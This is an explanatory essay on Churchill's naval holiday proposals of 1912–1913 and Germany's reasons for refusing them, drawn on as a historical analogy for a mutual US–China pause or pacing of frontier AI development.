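# Churchill's naval holiday offers of 1912–1913 and proposals for a mutual pause in frontier AI

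## What were Britain and Germany racing to build, and what would an AI pause stop?

Between 1898 and 1914, Britain and Germany competed to build modern battle fleets. The historian Dirk Bönker calls this the most spectacular part of a general naval build-up before the First World War in his encyclopedia article *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015). Once in 1912 and twice in 1913, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, publicly proposed that both countries begin no new battleships for a year. Germany never took up the proposal, which became known as the naval holiday. Today, some people who fear how fast artificial intelligence is progressing want the United States and China to halt or slow it together. Churchill's offers are a well-documented case of a leading power asking a rival that was behind to pause with it.

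### The dreadnought

Navies of the period measured their strength in capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battle cruisers. Until 1905 a typical battleship carried a few heavy guns and a larger number of medium ones. HMS Dreadnought, laid down at Portsmouth Dockyard in October 1905, carried ten 12-inch guns instead. Its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than most British battleships. All-big-gun capital ships were soon called dreadnoughts.

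The dockyard finished her in fourteen months, which was exceptional. The first American ships of the type took from December 1906 until early 1910, according to a companion article in 1914-1918-online. When Churchill presented the navy's budget to the House of Commons on 18 March 1912, he said that British ships normally took nearly three years from the fixing of the design to completion (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*). Four months later he told the Commons that large ships took two to three years and sometimes four.

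Dreadnought cost just under £1.8 million, according to *Dreadnought Class Battleship*, and her successors were bigger and more expensive. In March 1912 Churchill estimated that Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million by not building three capital ships, or somewhat more than £2 million each. A year later, in Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, he estimated that each month of work on a dreadnought cost roughly £100,000. Each ship drew on three annual budgets and joined the fleet two or three years after work began. Both governments therefore argued mainly about how many ships each would begin, since that settled the naval balance well in advance.

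Britain launched the first dreadnought in February 1906. Until then, Britain's naval lead had rested on a large stock of older battleships, which Germany had no prospect of matching soon. The dreadnought outclassed all of them, and both countries started with almost none, so a rival that could keep up a steady rate of building now had a chance to catch up.

The older ships still had some value. Churchill told the Commons in 1912 that if every dreadnought in the world sank that night, British superiority would be greater than it was. Britain had more dreadnoughts than any two other powers, so the remark shows that its lead in older ships was even larger. He expected that lead to shrink as the old ships aged, which affected how many new ones he thought Britain needed.

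### The German Navy Law and the British reply

The British Parliament voted money for ships each year, while Germany set the size of its fleet by law. The first Navy Law dated from 1898, and a second, in 1900, nearly doubled the planned fleet. Hansard (1911) records Reginald McKenna, Churchill's predecessor, listing the provisions for the Commons: 38 battleships, 14 large cruisers and 38 small cruisers under the law of 1900, with six more large cruisers under an amendment of 1906.

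The statute also set the age at which the navy would replace each ship, which together with the size of the fleet determined the building timetable. In 1908 an amendment cut the life of a battleship from 25 years to 20 without changing the fleet's nominal size. Old ships fell due for replacement sooner, so the number of large armoured ships that Germany began each year rose from three to four for the years 1908 to 1911. The replacements were dreadnoughts, so the fleet became stronger as well as newer.

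The Imperial Naval Office's draft memorandum *The Risk Fleet* (1900) put the future German battle fleet at two-thirds of England's strength. It argued that even if England built more ships, the English fleet could not grow as fast as the German one, because England had so many old vessels to replace. A German fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. According to Bönker, it was also meant to pressure Britain into accepting Germany as an equal in world affairs.

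After 1911 the timetable allowed only two new capital ships a year. A further amendment, often called the Novelle, became law in June 1912 and raised that figure. Churchill told the Commons in July that Germany would build three extra battleships, one to begin in 1913, one in 1916 and one at a date not yet fixed (Hansard, *Additional Number of Men and Boys*). He said the full establishment would be 41 battleships and 20 battle cruisers or large armoured cruisers. Replacing each ship after twenty years would require about three new capital ships a year for as long as the law stood.

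Churchill was less worried by the extra ships than by the number of vessels Germany would keep fully manned and ready to fight. The amendment created a third active squadron of eight battleships and added 15,000 officers and men. It would raise the number of battleships and large cruisers in full commission from 21 to 33, and nearly four-fifths of the German navy would be permanently ready for war. He put the extra cost at £10.5 million over six years.

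Churchill announced Britain's response to the amendment before Berlin published it. For years Britain had followed the two-power standard, which called for a fleet equal to the next two largest navies combined. Churchill replaced it with a standard based on Germany alone. Britain would have 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany would have under its existing law, a ratio of sixteen to ten, and would start building two ships for every one Germany added to that law. He warned that the sixteen-to-ten ratio was enough only while Britain's older battleships remained useful, and would have to rise as they declined.

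He also read out what this meant year by year from 1912. The totals below are simple addition.

| Extra German ships in six years | German ships begun each year | German total | British ships begun each year | British total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 21 |
| Two | 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 14 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25 |
| Three | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 15 | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 27 |

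With no extra ships Germany would begin nine fewer than Britain over the six years, and with three extra it would begin twelve fewer, as Churchill intended. In a February 1912 letter printed in his memoir *The World Crisis* (Churchill, 1923), he told Lord Fisher, the admiral behind the original Dreadnought, that nothing would dishearten Germany more surely than proof that all its efforts would leave it "more hopelessly behindhand in 1920". Under the same pledge, if Germany dropped ships from its programme, Britain would drop a larger number from its own, and the holiday proposal grew out of that promise.

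### Who controlled the building, and Haldane's visit to Berlin

Churchill, as First Lord of the Admiralty from October 1911, drew up the British naval programme, but he needed the Cabinet to approve it and the Commons to fund it. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, did not control shipbuilding, but any political promise that Germany might want in exchange for fewer ships had to come through him.

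Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, state secretary of the Imperial Naval Office, had designed Germany's Navy Law and, in Bönker's judgment, could veto any agreement to limit it. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor since 1909, wanted to build less to improve relations with Britain but could not overrule Tirpitz. Kaiser Wilhelm II could have overruled him, but the historian Maurer (2014) shows that he consistently sided with Tirpitz when the admiral and Bethmann Hollweg disagreed over armaments.

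The last serious attempt at a general bargain came in February 1912, when Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin. The financier Sir Ernest Cassel had prepared the way in January with a short memorandum in which Britain asked Germany to accept British naval superiority and not to enlarge its programme. In return, Britain would not obstruct German colonial expansion, and each country would declare that it would not join aggressive plans against the other. Bethmann Hollweg wanted Britain to go further and promise benevolent neutrality if Germany became entangled in a war. Haldane refused, because Britain could not then have helped France against a German attack. Wilhelm gave him a draft of the Novelle, which the Admiralty found worse than expected. Grey then offered to declare that Britain would make no unprovoked attack on Germany, but the German government asked him to add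 a pledge of neutrality in any war "forced upon Germany". Churchill thought such a pledge would have ended the Entente, Britain's understanding with France, and noted that Berlin was offering at most to modify the new law, not to withdraw it. The talks did have one small result, as Tirpitz later wrote that he had "sacrificed" one of the three extra battleships, though Churchill described the third ship in July 1912 as still in the law, without a date.

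### Frontier AI, compute, pause and pacing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, analysing documents or planning an experiment. Today's leading model falls behind the frontier when a developer produces a better one, much as the Dreadnought of 1906 was out of date by 1914.

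Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train AI models, run them for users, and carry out experiments to find better methods. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large number of internal values until the model does better on its training data and practice tasks. The same chips can often do all three jobs, so a limit on one use may free chips for the others.

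An AI pause is an agreement to stop developing AI beyond a stated level, either for a set time or until a condition is met. What it would forbid depends on how the parties define that level. If they defined it as an amount of compute, for example, developers could not start a training run above the limit, but they could still run existing models, train smaller ones and improve their methods. If the methods improved enough, a run below the limit might produce a model that would once have needed a run above it.

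The parties could instead set the level by what a model can do. This would also cover extra training of an existing model and any other work likely to take it past that level. It would be harder to apply, because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. A pause could also limit the supply of compute by stopping the manufacture of advanced chips or the construction of data centres. On its own, that would still let developers train new models on the chips they already had.

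Pacing means slowing improvement in AI capabilities without stopping it. A pacing agreement might cap yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, or require a minimum interval between model generations. It might also limit how much developers rely on AI systems to do AI research.

The navies had rough equivalents of pausing and pacing, although the comparison with AI is an inference that the naval historians don't propose. A naval holiday was a pause in which neither country would begin new capital ships for a year, while yards finished those already under construction and the fleets stayed at sea. Churchill had considered pacing first. In a letter to Grey on 31 January 1912, reprinted in *The World Crisis*, he suggested that Germany keep its Navy Law but carry it out over twelve years instead of six, by beginning its quota of ships every second year. Britain could then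 slow down too.

Neither arrangement would have limited the part of the Novelle that worried Churchill most. Even if Germany had laid down no new ships in 1913, it could still have manned its third squadron and kept most of its fleet ready for war through the winter. Similarly, a pause only on training new models would still let each side run many more copies of its existing models and use them for military work or research.

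## What did Churchill offer in 1912 and 1913?

Churchill made all three offers in speeches. In March 1914, according to Hansard, the MP Philip Morrell asked Grey whether the government had put any such proposal to Berlin. Grey replied that it had made none "otherwise than in public speeches", and that any official proposal would go through the Foreign Office. The terms are therefore found in the speeches, and they changed from one speech to the next, although all three offers are called a "naval holiday".

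### The "luxury" speech in Glasgow

On 9 February 1912, about five weeks before the first offer, Churchill spoke in Glasgow at a luncheon the Clyde Navigation Trustees gave for him (The Spectator, 1912). Haldane was in Berlin at the time. About two days earlier, Churchill had read in an evening paper that the Kaiser was announcing bills to enlarge the German army and navy, and he decided to respond in Glasgow.

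Extracts held by the Churchill Archives Centre include the passage that caused the trouble. Churchill called the British navy a necessity and the German navy "more in the nature of a luxury". He argued that Britain's existence depended on its navy and that Britain would lose its empire and accumulated wealth if its naval supremacy were impaired, whereas Germany had been a respected great power before it owned a single ship. He warned that if the competition grew sharper, Britain would increase both its number of ships and its margin over other navies, so a rival that built more would fall further behind.

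The fuller text that Churchill printed in his memoir also contains an early hint of the holiday. He told his audience that Britain would be the first power to welcome any slackening of the rivalry, and would meet it "not by words but by deeds".

In Germany, *Luxusflotte* ("luxury fleet") became an angry catchphrase. Much of the Liberal press in Britain also objected, and Churchill's Cabinet colleagues reproached him until Haldane came home and told them that the speech had helped. Haldane had used nearly the same arguments in Berlin and had read parts of the speech to the Kaiser and Tirpitz. The Times liked the speech's firm tone but thought "luxury" was a poor choice of word because Germany had seaborne trade to protect (*Naval Supremacy*, Papers Past). Churchill proposed a holiday in March, soon after telling Germans that they didn't really need their fleet.

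### March 1912: five British ships for three German

By 18 March Churchill had read the draft of the Novelle that Haldane had brought home. He thought revealing this would be a breach of faith, so he spoke hypothetically about what Britain would do if Germany kept to its existing law and what it would do if the rumours of an increase proved true.

Churchill first threatened to build two ships for every one that Germany added. Then, as Hansard records, he promised that Britain would answer any "retardation or reduction" in German building with "large and fully proportioned reductions" of its own, as soon as the German change was apparent. If Germany left out one year's ships, or even two years', Britain would "blot out" the matching ships in its own programme.

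Churchill used 1913 as an example, when he expected Germany to begin three capital ships, which would oblige Britain to begin five. If both countries took a holiday, none of the eight would be built. He added that by giving up three ships, Germany would get rid of five British ones, more than he expected it could hope to do in "a brilliant naval action".

The figures of three and five both assumed that Germany would enlarge its programme. Under the existing law, Churchill's schedule had Germany beginning two ships in 1913 and Britain three. One extra German ship therefore accounted for two of the five British ships he offered to give up. Germany would have gained, in part, relief from a threat he had made in the same speech. The two halves of the speech applied the same rule, first to German increases and then to German cuts, though Maurer calls them the stick and the carrot.

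The exchange needed no treaty because Britain could wait to see what Germany did. Churchill explained that Britain would not ordinarily begin its ships until Germany had started its own. If Germany laid down its three ships, Britain would lay down five, and if Germany laid down none, Britain would lay down none either. Neither government would give up its right to build, and either could resume building the following year. Churchill called it a plan "without diplomatic negotiation, without any bargaining", and without any limit on either country's sovereign freedom. He wanted the two parliaments and peoples to judge it for themselves.

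In 1913 Churchill argued against "entangling bargains" on the grounds that they would break down in disputes. The Haldane talks, which began with ships and stalled over British neutrality, suggest another reason, though this is an inference and Churchill did not give it in the speech. If each side only responded to what the other built, neither would have an occasion to ask for something else in return.

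The plan asked Germany only to refrain from building, but Germany had to go first. It would have had to let the usual time for starting its ships pass, relying on a minister's statement that Britain would then hold back too. Britain would do so only "within certain limits", and only if no dangerous development occurred elsewhere. Churchill did not say what the limits were or what would count as dangerous, so Britain would have decided both.

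He was also vague about whether the ships would be cancelled or merely delayed. He used "drop out", "blot out" and "wipe out", which suggest cancellation, but also "retardation", which suggests delay. He did not say whether Germany could build the three ships of 1913 a year later, on top of those already due in 1914. This was an obvious question because German law fixed the size of the fleet. He also did not name any class of British ship that would be exempt.

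Later in the speech Churchill applied the same principle to the fleet's readiness, which the holiday did not cover. He was reorganising the navy so that 49 battleships would eventually be available at the shortest notice, when he expected Germany to have 29. He said Britain would slow this down "if we are convinced that a corresponding retardation has begun elsewhere". He gave no figures, and being "convinced" was a vaguer test than whether a shipyard had begun a battleship.

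### March 1913: four British ships for two German

The Kaiser rejected the first offer, which was for 1913, in a private message. By the time Churchill presented his next naval budget, on 26 March 1913, the Reichstag had approved Germany's three ships for that year and he was asking the Commons for five. He said it was too late to change that year's plans and proposed a holiday in 1914 instead, or in 1915 if 1914 was too soon. Germany was due to begin two ships in 1914 and Britain four, and Churchill's published schedule had the same numbers for 1915.

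This time he addressed every naval power with a general argument for stopping. A warship's value, he said, depended almost entirely on the ships it might have to fight. A 30-knot ship had no greater advantage over a 27-knot ship than a 20-knot ship had over a 17-knot one, but it might cost twice as much. He compared the powers to half a dozen manufacturers who scrapped and replaced their machinery every year without increasing their output or profits. But a power that stopped alone would soon be outclassed. Their present ships, he said, were the best in the world until somebody built better ones, so he asked what harm any country would suffer if none of them began a new capital ship for twelve months.

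In Hansard, the mechanism at first seems the same as in 1912. Churchill called the German plans a "programme of causation" and the British plans a "programme of consequence". If Germany reduced or cancelled its programme, Britain would do the same, "not as a matter of bargain, but as a matter of fact". He even warned against having Grey press Berlin to build nothing in 1913, because Germany would refuse and recriminations would follow.

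The 1913 offer was less automatic in its details. If Germany wished to "postpone or cancel" its ships for 1914, Churchill said, it had "only to make it known", so he now expected Germany to declare a pause as well as stop building. He also said that an arrangement would probably involve other countries, since Britain and Germany would have to consider the programmes of France and Russia on one side and Austria and Italy on the other. He saw no insuperable difficulty in this, but bringing in four more governments would almost certainly have needed some diplomacy. In 1912 he had mentioned other navies mainly as a reason why Britain might not be able to follow a German cut.

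Ships from the rest of the British Empire raised another problem. Malaya had given Britain a battleship, and Canada was considering three more. Churchill had said that such ships would come on top of the 16:10 standard, and he expected the Empire as a whole to build nine capital ships in 1913. He asked how Germany could accept a holiday if the self-governing Dominions, such as Canada and Australia, might go on adding ships. He answered that a holiday would cover a particular year and take account of everything happening that year. He offered an arrangement for 1914 on behalf of "the British Empire as a whole". But earlier in the same speech he had said that each Dominion was absolutely free to choose its own course, and he did not explain how he could commit them.

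Some critics in the Commons thought the terms too generous to Germany. Five days later, the Conservative MP Bolton Eyres-Monsell complained that Britain was building fewer than two ships for each German one but offering to delay two for each one Germany delayed, which would shrink its lead if repeated (Hansard, 1913). He also mentioned that part of the German press had called the offer a trick, because Churchill had told the House that British shipyards were badly congested and then proposed a pause. Churchill denied that congestion was his reason, according to the Auckland Star (1913).

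### October 1913: a twelve-month postponement

In August an MP named King asked Churchill whether he would define the proposal more closely to meet the difficulties other powers might have with it. Churchill said he had nothing to add to his March statement (Hansard, 1913). But Bethmann Hollweg had told the Reichstag that his government was waiting for detailed proposals, and Churchill responded to this on 18 October at the Free Trade Hall in Manchester.

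*The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, printed a long report of the speech, available on Papers Past as *The "Naval Holiday"*. Churchill said the offer would fit on half a sheet of notepaper. If Germany delayed starting its two ships by twelve months from the ordinary date, Britain would delay its four "for exactly the same period". As in March, the pause would be in 1914 or, failing that, 1915. The Spectator (1913) gave the same summary of the terms.

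Because Churchill was now offering only a delay, the savings he claimed are harder to interpret. He said Britain would save nearly £12 million and Germany nearly £6 million, spread over three years. In July he had told the Commons that three extra capital ships would cost £8.5 million. At that price four ships would cost about £11.3 million and two about £5.7 million, so his savings were roughly the full price of the ships. A postponement would save that much only if every later programme also moved back a year. If Germany instead began the two delayed ships in 1915 alongside the two already due, it would still pay for all four. Churchill did not say whether he expected later programmes to move back or the delayed ships to be added to them.

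Britain was to lay down four ships to Germany's two, "apart from the Canadian ships or their equivalent" and anything that new developments in the Mediterranean might require. The words "or their equivalent" refer to a setback earlier in the year, when the Canadian Senate rejected a bill to pay for three battleships. This left the Admiralty three ships short of what it wanted for the Empire from the end of 1915. Churchill said in July that Britain could lay down three extra ships of its own to fill the gap (Hansard, 1913). For the time being, he had instead ordered three ships already in the 1913 programme about seven months early. This would help only until early 1916, and he expected to decide the following year whether to speed up more ships or add new ones.

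Given that statement, "their equivalent" seems to mean ships that Britain might build itself if Canada did not pay for them. On that reading, Britain could have postponed four ships and still begun as many as three others during the holiday, plus any it wanted for the Mediterranean, while Germany began none. This is an inference from the two speeches, and Churchill's statement in Manchester that the result would be "a complete holiday for one year" in big ships between the two countries is evidence against it. He did not reconcile that statement with the exemptions. In March he had answered the same worry by speaking for the whole Empire, so the October offer was less favourable to Germany on this point.

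He was also firmer about the other powers. He said Britain and Germany could not pause for a year unless others did, so any agreement between them would depend on negotiations with the rest. He hoped that one pause would lead to another. If Austria stopped building, Italy could stop, which would ease the pressure on France and Britain. Russia could safely join once Germany and its allies were building nothing, and the United States and then Japan might follow. He thought Britain and Germany would gain from working together on the attempt even if it failed. He expected arms manufacturers to object, and replied that ships already under construction would keep the yards busy.

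Churchill added that he would go no further unless the German government thought the time was right, because he did not want to seem to be putting Germany in the wrong. Lord Selborne, a former First Lord, told a Navy League dinner that such approaches belonged with the Foreign Office, and that alternating siren blasts with murmurs on the flute could only cause discord.

The pledge of March 1912 never took effect. In February 1914, an MP asked Churchill whether Germany had slowed or reduced its naval building since the pledge, and he answered that it had not (Hansard, 1914).

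| | 18 March 1912, House of Commons | 26 March 1913, House of Commons | 18 October 1913, Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday year | 1913 | 1914, or 1915 | 1914, or 1915 |
| German ships not begun | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| British ships not begun | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cancelled or delayed | Mostly the language of cancellation | Either | Delayed twelve months |
| Exempt ships | None named | None named; offer made for the whole Empire | Canadian ships "or their equivalent"; Mediterranean needs |
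| What Germany had to do | Not begin its ships | Make its wish known | Agree to postpone, and help persuade other powers |
| Other powers | No dangerous building elsewhere | Probably included | Had to take part |
| Savings named | Germany £6–7 million | None | Germany nearly £6 million, Britain nearly £12 million |

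## Why did Berlin refuse?

German officials raised many objections to the naval holiday between 1912 and 1914, some of them well founded. Better terms could have dealt with the practical objections, such as the one about the ships Britain expected from Canada. But Tirpitz and the Kaiser opposed any interruption of the Navy Law, whatever Britain offered in return. *Die Grosse Politik der Europäischen Kabinette 1871-1914* (Lepsius, Mendelssohn Bartholdy and Thimme, 1926), a collection of diplomatic records edited for the German Foreign Office, provides much of the evidence, including comments the Kaiser wrote in the margins of reports from London.

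### The replies, 1912 to 1914

The Kaiser answered the offer of March 1912 with a courteous private message telling Churchill that such an arrangement "would only be possible between allies". According to Maurer, the Kaiser privately called Churchill's speech "arrogant", and Bethmann Hollweg wrote that Churchill seemed to be "a firebrand past praying for". The German government sent no official reply. On the day Churchill spoke, Bethmann Hollweg also rejected the British Cabinet's latest political formula as "worthless to our purpose". Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, considers that the bargaining Haldane had begun was over by then, although London didn't yet know it.

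The second offer, in March 1913, got a public answer. Wilhelm von Stumm, who ran the political department of the German Foreign Office, drafted a statement in case the Reichstag asked about it. He called the idea too vague to judge, but promised that the government would certainly examine a precisely worded proposal. Bethmann Hollweg made similar points in the Reichstag on 7 April. He said that experts on both sides of the North Sea saw difficulties and that he knew of no particular support for the idea in Britain, so Germany could wait to see whether the British government made concrete proposals. He called it great progress that a British naval minister had even suggested the idea, but he left out Stumm's promise to examine a proposal. The Auckland Star's cable report, *Britain and Germany* (1913), made his answer sound more like an invitation, under the headline "Concrete proposals wanted".

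Three weeks later Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, reported that Churchill had told him at a dinner that the holiday was meant seriously and was undoubtedly practicable. Bethmann Hollweg wrote "Meo voto nein" ("in my opinion, no") next to this.

In June Churchill told Erich von Müller, the German naval attaché, that he intended to repeat the offer in the autumn in a more definite form. Lichnowsky advised Berlin to answer any such approach in as friendly and evasive a way as possible, perhaps by citing technical or economic difficulties. He also offered to tell Grey in confidence that Germany would prefer Churchill to drop the subject. The Kaiser wrote, "Yes, that would be very good," and the Foreign Office telegraphed his comment to London. The Kaiser also asked Sir Edward Goschen, the British ambassador in Berlin, to pass on a similar message "quietly and privately in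 the proper quarter". The German government was therefore trying to prevent concrete proposals while Bethmann Hollweg was officially waiting for them.

Churchill went ahead with his offer in Manchester in October. Richard von Kühlmann, in charge of the German embassy in London, recommended a friendly but clear refusal and hoped that German newspapers would not question Churchill's good faith. The Kaiser wrote that Germany would of course refuse, and that Churchill had no good faith to question.

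Berlin waited until February 1914 to refuse in public. The Spectator (1914) reported that Tirpitz told the Reichstag's budget committee that the idea of a holiday year "could not be realized". He added that Germany had received no positive proposals but would examine any with goodwill. The Poverty Bay Herald's *Rival Fleets* (1914) reported that Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, made the same point about proposals. Maurer reads Tirpitz's speech as a warning that Berlin would reject even a formal offer of a holiday. That reading is compatible with Tirpitz's promise of goodwill if he meant it for some other kind of proposal.

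Tirpitz was right that Britain had never put the idea to Germany officially. Two weeks later an MP asked Churchill what Britain had suggested, in what form and when. Churchill replied that the subject was "not suited for discussion by question and answer" (Hansard, 1914).

### Objections that better terms could have met

Müller sent Berlin five objections three days after Churchill's speech of March 1913:

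- Britain could build ships for the Dominions during the holiday.
- British yards built faster than German ones, so a year's pause would put Britain 33 per cent ahead. He did not explain the figure.
- Britain would gain time to relieve its overloaded yards and recruit the sailors it lacked.
- A pause would break the Navy Law.
- Other naval powers had to be considered.

Apart from the one about the Navy Law, these were complaints about the terms.

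Churchill himself had supplied the evidence for the complaint about British yards by telling the Commons how congested they were. Müller predicted that the yards would use a holiday to clear their backlog and could then return to building a battleship in two years. The Kaiser agreed, writing next to the offer that Churchill wanted to keep his lead and relieve his overburdened industry. Some Berlin newspapers added that German yards were short of work and would have to close, according to a cable in the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913).

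Whatever Churchill's motive, a holiday that stopped only new ships would have helped the country with more unfinished ones. To correct this, Britain could have offered to limit work on unfinished ships too, or to delay the holiday until its yards had caught up, but Churchill proposed neither in his speeches.

Maurer, citing the historian Volker Berghahn, also mentions a fear that idle German yards would lead to unemployment and social unrest. This fear is plausible but was probably not the deciding reason. Müller left it out of his five objections, and Lichnowsky had recommended citing economic difficulties as a tactful excuse. The holiday also covered only capital ships, so the government could have kept some yards busy with cruisers and destroyers.

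The complaint about ships from outside the British programme was stronger. In December 1912 Müller expected three battleships from Canada and one from Malaya to raise British building to five capital ships a year until 1917. He also pointed out that British yards had been building two battleships for Turkey, which the Royal Navy could easily absorb because they were similar to British types. When Churchill brought forward three British ships in June 1913 to make up for the missing Canadian ones, Müller accused him of keeping two sets of accounts. Britain applied the 16:10 standard to the North Sea and separately counted other ships as needed to protect the Empire, although they could all sail to the North Sea in a war.

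Kühlmann made the same point about the exemptions in the Manchester speech, arguing that Britain could use a ship anywhere once it was built. German officials had already been complaining about such ships for months when Churchill added the exemptions. A rule counting every capital ship begun anywhere in the Empire, or in a British yard for a foreign customer, would have met the objection.

A promise not to build the extra ships probably would not have changed Berlin's answer, because Tirpitz seemed willing to accept them. When the Kaiser learned that Churchill had brought the three ships forward, he wrote that he would have to bring forward four of his own to restore the ratio. Tirpitz did not support him, and said Germany had no need to get excited about occasional extra British ships, such as those from the colonies.

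Britain could do less about the objection concerning other navies. When Churchill said that an arrangement would have to take account of the other powers' programmes, the Kaiser wrote "especially our two neighbours", meaning France and Russia. In June, Müller asked Churchill about press reports that those two were negotiating a naval convention, which they had in fact concluded in July 1912. Churchill replied that the other powers would of course have to join, that he didn't yet know how, and that he was sure they would follow. By October he had made their participation a condition.

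Germany could reasonably worry about a holiday that left out France and Russia, and Churchill could not promise that they would join. France at least was unlikely to agree. Kühlmann heard that the Manchester speech had caused great alarm at the French embassy in London, where people thought Germany might accept and then join Britain in pressing everyone else to stop building. The French naval attaché left for Paris in a hurry.

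### A political understanding first

The Kaiser's remark about allies reflected a German preference for settling political relations before discussing ships. Langhorne quotes a German ambassador telling Grey that the two countries should first create "a thoroughly good and healthy atmosphere", and that they would then see it was absurd to go on competing. Langhorne judges that in 1912 Germany wanted unconditional British neutrality, "which even a Liberal Cabinet could not give".

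A British promise of neutrality was the change to the offer most likely to have produced a different answer. Bethmann Hollweg had wanted one from Haldane, and it would have given him a concession to weigh against Tirpitz's objections. But Haldane had refused it for France's sake, and it is unclear how much Germany would have cut its shipbuilding in return.

By 1913 Berlin had less reason to limit its fleet in exchange for better relations with Britain. The two governments had worked together over the Balkan wars, and relations had already improved without a naval agreement. Lichnowsky concluded that relations could keep improving under the existing Navy Law, as long as Germany did not add to it. He advised Berlin to be wary of any naval agreement, because each side would interpret the terms differently and accuse the other of cheating.

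The Kaiser thought that relations with Britain had improved because of the German fleet. On 9 October 1913, nine days before the Manchester speech, Churchill told an audience in Dundee that a country safe from attack found it easier to get on with others. He meant Britain, but the Kaiser took the remark as an endorsement of his own policy and wrote that England was coming closer "not in spite of, but because of" his navy. He also wrote that the English always mistook concessions for weakness and cowardice. Someone who believed this would have expected a pause to do harm, even on generous terms.

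### Objections to any holiday

Churchill argued that a joint pause would leave the relative strength of the two fleets unchanged. Müller replied that this mattered less to Germany than its main aim, which was to reach the strength set by the Navy Law on schedule. He also expected that building three ships a year would gradually bring the German fleet up to two-thirds the size of the British one. The timetable for 1914 and 1915 already fell short of that rate, and a holiday would have added a year with no new ships.

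Other opponents treated the law as a legal obstacle. The Kreuzzeitung, the leading Conservative newspaper, pointed out that any change needed the consent of the Federal Council and the Reichstag, according to *A Naval Holiday* (1913), a report in the Dominion, a New Zealand paper. The British naval attaché in Berlin, Captain Henderson, thought that going back on the programme was "practically a constitutional impossibility". He believed that the German government might have liked to spend the money on a new insurance scheme, but that the public had come to believe in a fleet of a definite size by a definite date and the agitation for the navy was too strong.

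The Reichstag could have overcome the legal difficulty by passing an amendment that moved every date back by a year. It had already amended the Navy Law three times. But another amendment would have shown that the timetable could be slowed as well as speeded up. Müller and Lichnowsky both thought Churchill's real aim was to make a breach in the law, and such an amendment would have done that.

Tirpitz had particular reason to fear a breach. *Decay* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) describes how Eduard von Capelle, his most loyal collaborator, warned him in June 1912 that there was no money for any further increase and that the navy would struggle even to keep up with improvements in speed and guns. Tirpitz felt isolated and feared that his life's work would fail. If he could not expect another law soon, he had more reason to protect the existing one.

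Tirpitz also worried that the Reichstag might like the idea of a naval holiday. In late spring 1913, as Maurer recounts, he complained that the burden of new defence spending and the general wish for an understanding with England would "pave the way for Churchill's plans". He found the mood in the Reichstag "not now so unfavorable" to a holiday. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had been the Reichstag's largest party since January 1912, and successive treasury secretaries also wanted to hold down the navy's budget.

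If Tirpitz feared that Churchill's proposal would tempt deputies, he may have overestimated the danger. After the Manchester speech, almost every important German newspaper rejected the proposal. The Dominion reported that Captain Persius, the naval expert of the Tageblatt, was practically alone in supporting Churchill, and that even he did not see how Germany could limit its fleet when the Navy League opposed it. The Morgenpost, a democratic paper, wanted the government to ask Britain for a precise plan through diplomatic channels. Still, if Tirpitz did have this fear, better terms would have increased it.

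Tirpitz's instructions to Müller are the best evidence that he objected to the holiday in principle. Before reporting on his June conversation with Churchill, Müller asked the Imperial Naval Office what he should write. Captain Hopman, replying on Tirpitz's behalf, told him to stress that Churchill mainly wanted to delay or prevent the lawful expansion of the German fleet, a point Müller had not made in his first account. If Churchill raised the subject again, Müller was to behave as if the navy did not reject a holiday in principle, and to frighten him with the prospect of a new outcry in the press. Lepsius and colleagues conclude that Tirpitz opposed the holiday in principle but preferred to plead political reasons. Müller's report of 20 June, a long statement of the German case, was therefore partly written to the Naval Office's instructions.

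The Kaiser objected to Britain having any say in the size of his fleet. In February 1914 he told Bethmann Hollweg that he wanted the subject of arms limitation dropped for good. He wrote that England was "protesting against my right to decide on the sea power required by Germany".

Churchill had tried to avoid this objection by leaving each government free to build as it liked. The Kaiser agreed with that part, writing "correct" in the report of the March 1913 speech beside the statement that both nations needed a free hand. But when he came to the suggestion that Germany might give up its ships for 1914 or 1915, he wrote that it had no intention of doing so. The Kreuzzeitung argued that accepting would amount to admitting that Germany had built its fleet against England. It said it would not tolerate such interference even from a minister of an allied monarchy, which undermines the Kaiser's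 suggestion that allies could have made the arrangement.

The Kaiser's marginal notes are not always a reliable guide to what he would do. In December 1912 he covered a telegram from Bethmann Hollweg with angry objections, then told the head of his civil cabinet that he agreed with it completely. Bethmann Hollweg suspected that the Kaiser had written the notes partly with Tirpitz in mind. But the chancellor was asking him to keep quiet about plans for additional ships, not to suspend the existing law. The Kaiser's notes on suspending that law are consistent with his letter of 1914 and with everything his government did.

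### The 16:10 ratio and the army bill

In February 1913 Tirpitz seemed to be moving towards Britain's position. He told the budget committee that Churchill's ratio of 16 to 10 was acceptable for the battle fleet. He said the ratio would make Germany hard to attack, the Navy Law would provide it, and Germany needed no more. The statement caused a stir in the British press, and MPs asked ministers for their view of it (Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany*).

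Tirpitz had conceded very little. Churchill had been counting dreadnoughts, but the next day Tirpitz explained that he was counting squadrons of eight battleships, of which Britain planned eight and Germany five. When Churchill accepted this comparison in March, Müller was delighted, because the Navy Law fitted the ratio without any change and cruisers did not count. He thought Churchill had strengthened the law while trying to weaken it.

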